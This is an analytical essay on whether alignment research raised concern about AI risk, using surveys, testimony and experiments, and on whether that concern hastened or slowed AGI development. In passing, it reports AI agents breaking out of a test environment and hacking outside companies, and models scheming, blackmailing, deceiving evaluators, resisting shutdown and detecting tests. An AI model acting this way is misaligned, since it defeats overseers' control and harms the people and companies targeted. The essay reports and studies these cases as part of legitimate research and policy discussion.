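Kosoy hoped that more people would take AI risk seriously if alignment became a well-known and respectable subject. By late 2026 a great many people did. But her argument holds only if respected research caused some of that concern, and there are other obvious explanations. AI systems got visibly better, famous scientists began to warn about them, and AI agents did alarming things that made the news.

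These causes are hard to separate because they often work together. A professor who has ignored AI risk for years might be startled by a new chatbot, hear a colleague's warning, and only then read a paper on alignment. The paper made a difference only if the professor would have been less worried, or worried about something else, without it.

### What AI researchers think

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that focuses on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It was still preparing the 2024 results in October 2025, when it published an *FAQ* about its methods.

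*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The researchers had invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so roughly 14% took part. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median among the 1,321 who answered was 5%. The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher numbers.

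The typical estimate doesn't seem to have risen in the years before that. AI Impacts asked in 2016, and again in 2022 with 738 respondents, how likely it was that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median answer was 5% both times. Alignment research grew throughout this period, so if it changed minds, it didn't change enough of them to move the median.

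Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an extinction threat. Grace and colleagues checked whether some kinds of researcher were more likely to respond and found mostly similar rates, but they couldn't find out the opinions of people who didn't reply.

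*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by letting people answer in their own words. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. About 7.6% started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) all came up more often. Asked about AI as a whole, 87% thought its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

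O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers regard AI as a fairly normal technology. Their result can be reconciled with the AI Impacts one, because a researcher who puts a 5% chance on extinction may still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. People can also see both high risks and high benefits in AI, as 41% of 2,352 scientists did in another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues describe. But the low ranking of extinction matters for Kosoy's argument, because someone who gives it a 5% chance and then thinks about other things is unlikely to change jobs over it.

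Those answers predate most of the experiments that caught models scheming or blackmailing people. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Concern has probably grown since 2024, but the survey question was about policy, so it doesn't measure by how much. A researcher may want a slowdown for other reasons, such as protecting people's jobs.

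Researchers still use the 2023 survey as a benchmark. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the survey's extinction question. The models' median estimate was 10%, twice the human median. Models learn from what people write and from how companies train them, so their agreement is poor evidence about the danger.

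### Do people who know the research worry more?

If alignment research persuades people, those who know it well should be more worried than those who don't. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this pattern among 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. He defined "expert" broadly, including graduate students.

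Respondents rated how well they knew several safety concepts, including *scalable oversight* (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and *instrumental convergence* (the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on). Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. More respondents (47%) knew the alignment problem itself well or fairly well.

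People who knew more about instrumental convergence were somewhat less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

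That may be true, but the correlation can't establish it. Worried people have a reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may come first. Someone who expects AGI within ten years may become both more worried and more curious about alignment, without either causing the other. People already interested in the subject were probably also more willing to fill in a survey about it, as Field acknowledges.

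The mix of respondents could also explain much of the correlation, even if learning the vocabulary had never changed anyone's mind. Ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme in which Field did the study. Safety researchers know the vocabulary because of their job, and they agreed less than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 1.57 on a five-point scale compared with 3.27. Ten people could have this much effect because the correlation is weak. At −0.23, it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

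Field's own results also suggest that people can accept an idea from alignment research without knowing the research. Most respondents barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Those who agreed may have read about the idea elsewhere, seen it in a film or worked it out for themselves.

### The public and politicians

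Ordinary Americans were worried about AI well before 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% answered somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A larger share, 63%, thought AI was likely to become too advanced for people to control.

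In a Politico poll conducted by Public First on 13–15 September 2026, 78% of Americans saw at least some risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain. Another 7% saw no risk. Respondents preferred pausing the development of more advanced systems to continuing it, by 48% to 31%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a poll from the same month, describes a public that wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

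The rise from 53% to 78% does not show a trend, because someone who sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could truthfully say there is some risk without calling disaster likely.

Politico's poll also came at the end of an unusually eventful few weeks. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a widely read account of OpenAI agents that worked together to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face (Thompson, 2026, *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*). Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Days later, another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped invent RLHF, then warned of a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very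 soon (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* credits the sudden alarm to these incidents and warnings. None of them was a research paper, but some were connected to alignment research. Christiano's warning carried weight partly because of his work on alignment. Outsiders could also tell what the escaped agents were trying to do because the agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages and often wrote out their reasoning, the kind of record that alignment researchers had urged developers not to spoil. Coxon, who said that AI developers were behaving irresponsibly, had authority because he had been one himself. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities.

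Thompson reports that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new AI safety rules after the resignation. It is harder to know how many of them had changed their minds, because a politician may call for rules out of fear of AI or because voters fear it.

### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. In early 2023 both came to think that AI might endanger humanity, and both have explained why.

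Their main reason was progress in AI. When Hinton left Google that spring, he said "I have suddenly switched my views" on whether machines would become more intelligent than people (Fortune, 2023). He had spent his last years there looking for learning methods more like the brain's, and found that they didn't work as well at large scale as the standard method for training neural networks. Many copies of a digital model can also learn different things at once and pool what they have learned, which people can't do. In an interview published by The Singju Post, he said he became really nervous when he saw that digital intelligence might simply be better than biological intelligence.

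Hinton told the Nobel Prize organisation in December 2024 that he wished he had worried sooner. He had always assumed that superintelligence, meaning AI far more intelligent than people, was "a long way off" (*Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*). He said Alan Turing had already implied in the early 1950s that people would be finished once machines became smarter than them. He explained the delay by saying that most people don't think about such a problem until it gets close.

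Bengio had encountered the argument much earlier and more directly. David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised about a decade before, was already very concerned about AI risk. Bengio admits in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”* that he didn't pay much attention. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a book on the control problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. He explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that the book made him more aware of the danger, but he still thought AI research was on a good course.

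Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. Bengio looked for its failures at first and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed, and GPT-4 reasoned better still. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but now he estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started reading more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He calls this conclusion critically important.

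Research therefore contributed to Bengio's change of mind twice but did not start it. In the Obsolete interview, he describes the combination as "one plus one equals two". He had learned from Russell's book that control was hard, and then learned from ChatGPT that the problem might arrive soon.

The two lessons have more effect together, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 10% chance of superhuman AI in the next 20 years, and a 2% chance that people would fail to control it. The risk is then 0.2%. If a new model leads the scientist to raise the first figure to 80%, the risk becomes 1.6%. If a book instead leads them to raise the second to 20%, the risk becomes 2%. If both happen, it becomes 16%. A person who has absorbed only one of the lessons could reasonably go on as before, which is more or less what Bengio did between 2019 and 2022.

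Hinton also makes an argument found in alignment theory. "There's a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals: get more control," he told the New Yorker (Rothman, 2023, *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*). Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence. Hinton may have thought of it himself, but they had been refining the argument for years, and anyone newly alarmed by ChatGPT could find it already worked out.

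Bengio was influenced by people as well as by research. He credits Hinton's May 2023 talk in Cambridge with explaining why AI as capable as people would quickly become more capable. He also thinks often of his grandchild, who was 20 months old when he wrote about his change of mind. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), he again spoke of his children's future and said that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. Krueger's example is less encouraging, because a respected professor ignored a worried student for years.

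Two famous converts are a poor sample, since people who change their minds get interviewed far more often than people who don't. Yann LeCun shared their Turing Award, watched the same models improve and could read the same papers, yet he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at practically zero. But a larger group gives a similar picture to the two converts. When 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), most of those whose comments appear with it wrote about the speed of AI progress. One cited research, naming two tests in which AI agents find and exploit real security holes.

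Hinton and Bengio then became famous advocates. Hinton recalled in an interview for the University of Edinburgh that he used his departure from Google to counter the view that the threat was science fiction. If alignment research helped even a little to persuade people like them, it may have influenced, through them, millions of others who never heard of it. In late 2023, Bengio guessed that the share of machine learning researchers who paid attention to existential risk had risen from 0.1% to perhaps 5%. He laughed as he said it, so the figures are only an impression.

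### Two attempts at a direct test

Testimony depends on people's memories of their own reasoning. An experiment can measure opinions before and after people meet the arguments.

In his survey, Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short readings. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents rated their agreement with the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the warnings did not clearly raise it more than the magazine article did.

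Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Some participants wanted better evidence, and one complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Russell's passage was the best received. In 2022 Vael Gates had interviewed around 100 AI researchers about risk and found that they preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material. That supports Kosoy's belief in respectability, because it suggests that engineers are more willing to listen to a field that looks like their own.

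The other test took place at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, now president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after on how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

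About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended heavily on what people already knew.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
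| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is decent evidence that arguments can change newcomers' views, at least briefly. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because people who go to a talk with that title are unusual. Their median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, ten times what AI researchers gave in 2023. There was no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Some people may also have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk.

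The experts in Field's study barely changed their views, while the newcomers at Harvard did, which would make sense if people's views become more fixed as they learn more. But neither study tested alignment research in the narrow sense, since Field's participants read essays and Soares's audience heard an argument. To find out whether research findings persuade people, researchers could show one group an experiment in which a model deceives its testers, show another group an equally impressive feat of programming by the same model, and compare the groups' answers a month later.

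### How officials use alignment findings

Officials have mainly drawn on demonstrations of models misbehaving in tests. In June 2025, an expert group convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, reported growing evidence of scheming by AI models. That September, Newsom signed a law that requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that increases the risk of catastrophe.

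The law makes an exception for deception during a test designed to bring it out, so its drafters evidently knew that researchers run such tests. This is a clear case of alignment research shaping what a government watches for. It is weaker evidence that the research is why legislators took the risk seriously. In 2024, before most of the demonstrations existed, California's legislature had already passed a stricter AI bill, which Newsom vetoed.

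Campaigners also use the demonstrations. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a voter survey by an advocacy group, cites controlled tests in which models deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown as part of the case for regulation. Its summary also mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons, lost jobs and the demands of data centres. A voter or legislator who accepts the case may have been persuaded by any of these.

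The *International AI Safety Report* gives alignment research more official standing. In November 2023, the British government commissioned Bengio to lead the report, which Obsolete describes as the first serious attempt at an AI counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Bengio explained that the climate panel does no research of its own and summarises existing science for governments. The first full AI report appeared in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and an advisory panel representing 30 countries. The second, in February 2026, noted that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, a finding from alignment research.

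A minister who can't judge a paper on deceptive models can still cite a report that their own government helped oversee. This is close to the respectability Kosoy had in mind. But much of it came from outside alignment research. Governments trusted the report partly because Bengio led it, and he had earned his reputation by making neural networks more capable.

### Can safety research reassure people?

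Alignment research could also make people worry less, by letting them feel that somebody else is dealing with the problem. Bengio describes this happening to him. Before 2023, he thought it was good that some people studied AI safety but was "quite content" to carry on with his own work on making AI reason better. A large and respected safety field might have this effect even more than a small one.

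Some reassurance is justified. At Harvard, the only two experts who changed their estimates lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh one of the counterarguments, that because language models learn from human writing, they may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. Two people are too few to prove anything, but people ought to worry less if research shows that a danger is smaller than they feared. Reassurance is a problem when a company's safety work makes people feel safer without making them safer, as a rising benchmark score can.

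Other critics accuse companies of the opposite, using fear as publicity. An executive who says a product might end the world is also saying that it is extremely powerful. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, presented the Politico poll as a sign that the public believed what AI leaders said about their own technology. O'Donovan and colleagues sensibly recommend scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake in the technology they assess, though this applies equally to an executive who says there is nothing to fear.

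A company can benefit from both messages if customers conclude that AI is dangerous and that this company is the one to trust with it. Anthropic's blackmail experiment only partly fits this explanation. It drew attention to how capable the models were, but Anthropic's own model behaved worse in it than DeepSeek's, which made the experiment poor advertising for the company. The polls also suggest that if companies meant their safety research to calm the public, it failed.

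The publicity objection is a bigger problem among AI researchers. In O'Donovan's survey, 5.1% named hype as their biggest worry about AI, a larger share than named existential risk. A researcher who already thinks companies exaggerate what AI can do may dismiss a frightening result from one of them as marketing. Companies have the best access to the most advanced models, so they are well placed to produce the most striking demonstrations, but those are the ones such a researcher is most likely to dismiss. A result would be harder to ignore if a university or government institute replicated it.

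## Does taking AI risk seriously slow AGI development or speed it up?

Some people who believe that AI could cause a catastrophe have asked governments to slow its development, others have founded or led the companies that build it, and a few have done both. The wider concern that Kosoy hoped for could therefore do good or harm.

### Worried people started the companies

Shane Legg was active on LessWrong in its early years and gave talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that by the time he joined DeepMind in 2018, Legg had recently set up a team to work on AGI safety and another, more secretive team to work on AGI itself. Some of Ngo's friends at DeepMind called the secretive one the "danger team".

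OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an email to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, because he had got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about a fierce critic, but he knew first-hand how OpenAI began.

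Dario Amodei pushed OpenAI to build its larger language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left and co-founded Anthropic, which he still runs. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He decided the size of the danger depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could reduce it for everyone. Other companies would copy its safety techniques and compete with it for responsible employees, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

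Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Ngo compares the alignment community to a peace movement whose warnings inspire new weapons departments. A general who hears that a bomb could destroy a city also learns that such a bomb might work. The comparison understates the community's responsibility, since some of its members ran the AI companies themselves. It also overlooks the people those companies employ to make their models refuse harmful requests, work that weapons departments don't usually have an equivalent for.

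A reader of *What just happened?* thought that if more people learned how important AGI could be, some of them were bound to race to build it, either because they didn't believe the warnings or because they thought the winner would have the most influence over safety.

It's less clear that worry about AI caused these decisions. Founders have good reasons to describe an ambition as a duty, and an ambitious person might have started an AI company anyway. Ngo admits that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. If the founders mainly wanted those things, alignment arguments gave them a respectable reason to do what they already wanted to do. The arguments could still have helped them recruit employees who needed such a reason.

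### Why building AGI seemed like the safe choice

The most familiar reason for people worried about AI risk to build AGI themselves is that a careful group should get there first. But a new group entering the race makes it closer, and the existing groups may hurry in response. OpenAI tried to deal with this in its charter, which promised that if a careful project came close to AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI and Anthropic are still competitors. Yudkowsky also warns that newly persuaded groups will usually understand alignment poorly, and such a group can easily think it is the careful one.

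Amodei says the race to the top works to some extent from behind, and he doesn't describe Anthropic's strategy as a plan to finish first. But he admits that a leading company does more to pull others up and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Another argument was that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, Amodei said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Geoffrey Irving, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Sebastian Mallaby for the book *The Infinity Machine* that the team had struggled to make models follow instructions and then decided to "just make the language models stronger".

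This argument has some merit, since researchers couldn't have learned much about blackmail or deception from a model that barely understood a conversation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense for the same reason, and compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a developer can always say that the next model will be more informative. Some useful experiments also didn't need a stronger model. The forum post *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* suggests that researchers could have given small, old models much more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and watched how their characters changed, with little chance of disaster.

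The third argument concerned sudden jumps in progress. An *overhang* is progress that developers could make quickly but haven't made yet, for example because nobody has spent much money on it. Suppose the most anyone would pay to train a model is $100 billion. If the largest project already costs $10 billion, a sudden rush of money can make it only ten times bigger. If the largest project costs $1 billion, the same rush can make it a hundred times bigger, and people would have less time to adapt as it grows. Paul Christiano used this kind of reasoning to defend some work that advanced capabilities, because he thought restraint now could lead to faster and more abrupt progress later.

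Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) replies that using up an overhang means discovering abilities sooner, which is how capabilities advance. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning. A small group around the game AI Dungeon knew about it a few years before it became widely known, and companies trained their models to do it only after that. Conjecture thinks this delay slowed progress considerably. If discoveries also help people make further discoveries, a small early push can bring dangerous systems forward by much more than it seemed to at the time.

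Ngo's more damaging objection is that the argument works only if something else will hold AI back later, but people worried about AI found reasons to speed up nearly everything that could have held it back, including algorithms, investment and even visas for AI researchers. He remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress on algorithms would reduce an overhang of computer chips. Ngo was shocked to learn later that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase that overhang.

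The overhang argument may still be right in particular cases, but Conjecture advises demanding overwhelming evidence before acting on it, for two reasons. First, investors and employers reward people who find arguments for going faster, so many more people will look for them. Second, any one group can speed up without the others' agreement, so the most optimistic group ends up deciding for everyone.

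### Would others have built the same systems?

Hao argues that only OpenAI could have produced its enormous models and the race they started. Ngo thinks this ignores the falling cost of computing, which would eventually have let other groups build such models. Google's researchers didn't need a fear of AGI to invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, or to build the conversational models Meena and LaMDA before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022.

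But "sooner or later" could mean a long delay. DeepMind had many excellent researchers and still paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models, because its leaders expected AGI to come from agents that learned in simulated worlds. Mallaby credits Irving, a researcher who cared about safety, with changing this when he moved there from OpenAI. Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he urged them to catch up. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

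Later competitors weren't far behind. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Meta's open model scored one point below Anthropic's best on an index of model capabilities in July 2024, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. The post argues from this that restraint by the three leading companies alone would have achieved little. That argument is good for 2025 but weaker for 2019, because Meta and xAI could copy methods that OpenAI had already shown to work, and xAI was founded by Elon Musk, who had warned about AI for years.

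A reasonable guess is that people worried about AI risk brought large language models forward by one to three years, though nobody can measure this. How much it matters depends on what people would have done with the time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are worth studying. If his early work at OpenAI only moved the whole sequence of models forward by two years, researchers would still have the same amount of time between today's models and dangerous ones. But slow work that doesn't need the models, including theory like Kosoy's and most legislation, would have lost two years. If the early work also sped up later progress, as Conjecture fears, researchers also lost some of the time between today's models and dangerous ones.

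### What concern has made safer

People worried about AI risk also set up safety teams at AI companies and wrote the companies' safety policies. Legg started DeepMind's AGI safety team when few people there took AGI seriously. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 on what it would do as its models became more dangerous, and Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. Ngo, who criticises Anthropic severely, credits it for not releasing its chatbot before ChatGPT came out.

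Some of these achievements didn't last. OpenAI created a team to align superhuman AI, then dissolved it. According to *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Anthropic informally committed not to release models more capable than its rivals', but abandoned that commitment in June 2024. Google DeepMind's policy lets it take into account whether rivals already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, since its own release would then add little danger. Each company can act reasonably by that standard while all of them continue to develop more capable models.

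The three companies with the longest ties to alignment research also ranked highest on the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index. Companies whose founders weren't worried about AI risk would probably still have hired people to stop chatbots from insulting customers, but perhaps not to find out whether a model would blackmail its developers. But xAI failed the index's assessment even though its founder was worried about AI risk, so a worried founder does not guarantee a careful company.

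### The calls for a slowdown

Since the summer of 2026, many people inside the AI companies have asked for help in slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the events that preceded these requests. In June, Anthropic called for a mechanism for a coordinated global pause in AI development, and disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the breakout that Patel later wrote about, in which its agents hacked at least two outside companies.

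A week later, employees of the leading companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted the means to slow down if that became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown now. SmarterX lists Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers.

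Pachocki soon went further. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

Amodei called for a slower pace that September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, more capable but no better aligned, might take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could promise only the first of these by itself, and it did. In November he proposed legislation that would also require risk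 assessments and outside testing, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Altman and Musk responded favourably in September. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wanted regulation, but not regulation designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. Some lawmakers thought slowing down was not enough, and Common Dreams' *'Hit the Brakes'* (2026) reports their demands for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence.

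The Trump administration was more hostile. Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the alarm as a political ploy and suggested that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had been "orchestrated". Sacks later called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote on 1 December that the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". The next day, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked on the same day for strict limits.

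The charge of self-interest is hard to dismiss, since a leading company gains if the law keeps its competitors behind. But competitors who were behind also gave their support, which self-interest doesn't easily explain. A simpler explanation is that each company would prefer everyone to slow down but expects to lose if it slows down alone.

### What has actually changed

Much less has happened than people have called for. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and board oversight. It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms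 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei called the accord a start, while Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The companies didn't slow down that day. OpenAI launched a range of more independent AI products. Altman said the company would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described how the company could become worth more than $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

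None of the following measures limits how fast a company may build a more capable model. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In his November essay, Amodei credits the White House with steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. California's 2025 law is binding, but it mostly holds companies to safety plans they wrote themselves, so a company with a weak plan has little to comply with. The US government's June order against Anthropic was meant to keep two models from foreigners, not to slow development.

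Evaluators who work inside AI companies may still matter later, because they could tell a regulator whether a company was obeying a limit on the pace of AI development. Nobody outside the companies can do that now. But this benefit depends on a future law, so it is less certain than the acceleration that has already happened.

### Founders and everyone else

Persuading ten billionaires and a hundred gifted engineers that AI is dangerous could speed up its development even if persuading ten million voters would slow it down, because a few worried people can start a company without anyone's permission, while passing a law takes many more. The order in which people become concerned also matters. In the 2010s, alignment arguments circulated mainly among people who were unusually likely to work in technology or invest in it, and most of the public heard them only after worried people had started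 AI companies.

Greater fame for alignment research now looks better on this question because most of the new people it reaches won't be able to build an AGI, and many of them will be able to vote. Starting a leading AI company has also become too expensive for most people, though a famous researcher such as Sutskever can still do it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base of support may be the only way for people in the field to get what they want, and describes a protest outside Anthropic's office in March.

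The public's concern hasn't yet had much effect on the pace of AGI development. In September 2026, more Americans favoured pausing advanced AI than continuing it, but the accord signed two weeks later asked the companies to regulate themselves. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders in October. This might help either those who want to slow development or those who want to speed it up, because a politician who is tired of hearing about catastrophe from the people building AI may decide to restrain them or to ignore their warnings.

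### Should worried people leave?

Many worried employees say that if they left, the company would keep its chips, data and customers and build the same model with less attention to alignment. The strength of this argument depends on the job. If an engineer who helps train the main model leaves, the company may find an equally good replacement within a few months, in which case the engineer's decision changes little. A safety researcher who can delay a dangerous release is harder to replace, because the next person in that job may not want to delay it.

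The counterargument is that these employees also help build the AI they fear. Irving, who later left the industry to work for the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote that safety work at the companies both improved safety and sped up AI progress. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct but "found them uneasy to live in day to day". One researcher who answered Ngo said that most people in this position gradually come to see their job as harmless or even helpful, rather than knowingly trading safety for money.

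Ngo mainly complains that employees keep quiet. He took Christiano's association with OpenAI as a commitment not to discuss openly what AGI companies were doing. That September, Christiano did warn the public about losing control of AI, but employers can more easily accept a warning about the technology than criticism of their own decisions.

People who never join an AI company can speak freely, but they may get little attention. The researcher who answered Ngo belongs to ACS, a small research group. He says that in early 2023 the group saw several ways to make language models more capable and chose not to pursue them. Nobody gave the group credit for this, and it had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Daniel Kokotajlo, by contrast, became well known as a critic of OpenAI after working there. The public listens most to people like him and Coxon, who first did the work that the critics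 wish nobody had done.

Staying doesn't guarantee influence either. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, most of the staff sided with him and he returned within days. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* imagines a dispute that worried employees could win if they made up half of a company, but they make up only 5%. They would then do better to recruit colleagues before starting the dispute. The post also suggests that employees, unlike the signers of the July letter, pledge to quit only once enough of them have signed, so that nobody gives up a job for nothing and the company can't easily replace everyone who leaves.

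## Has alignment research itself advanced AI capabilities?

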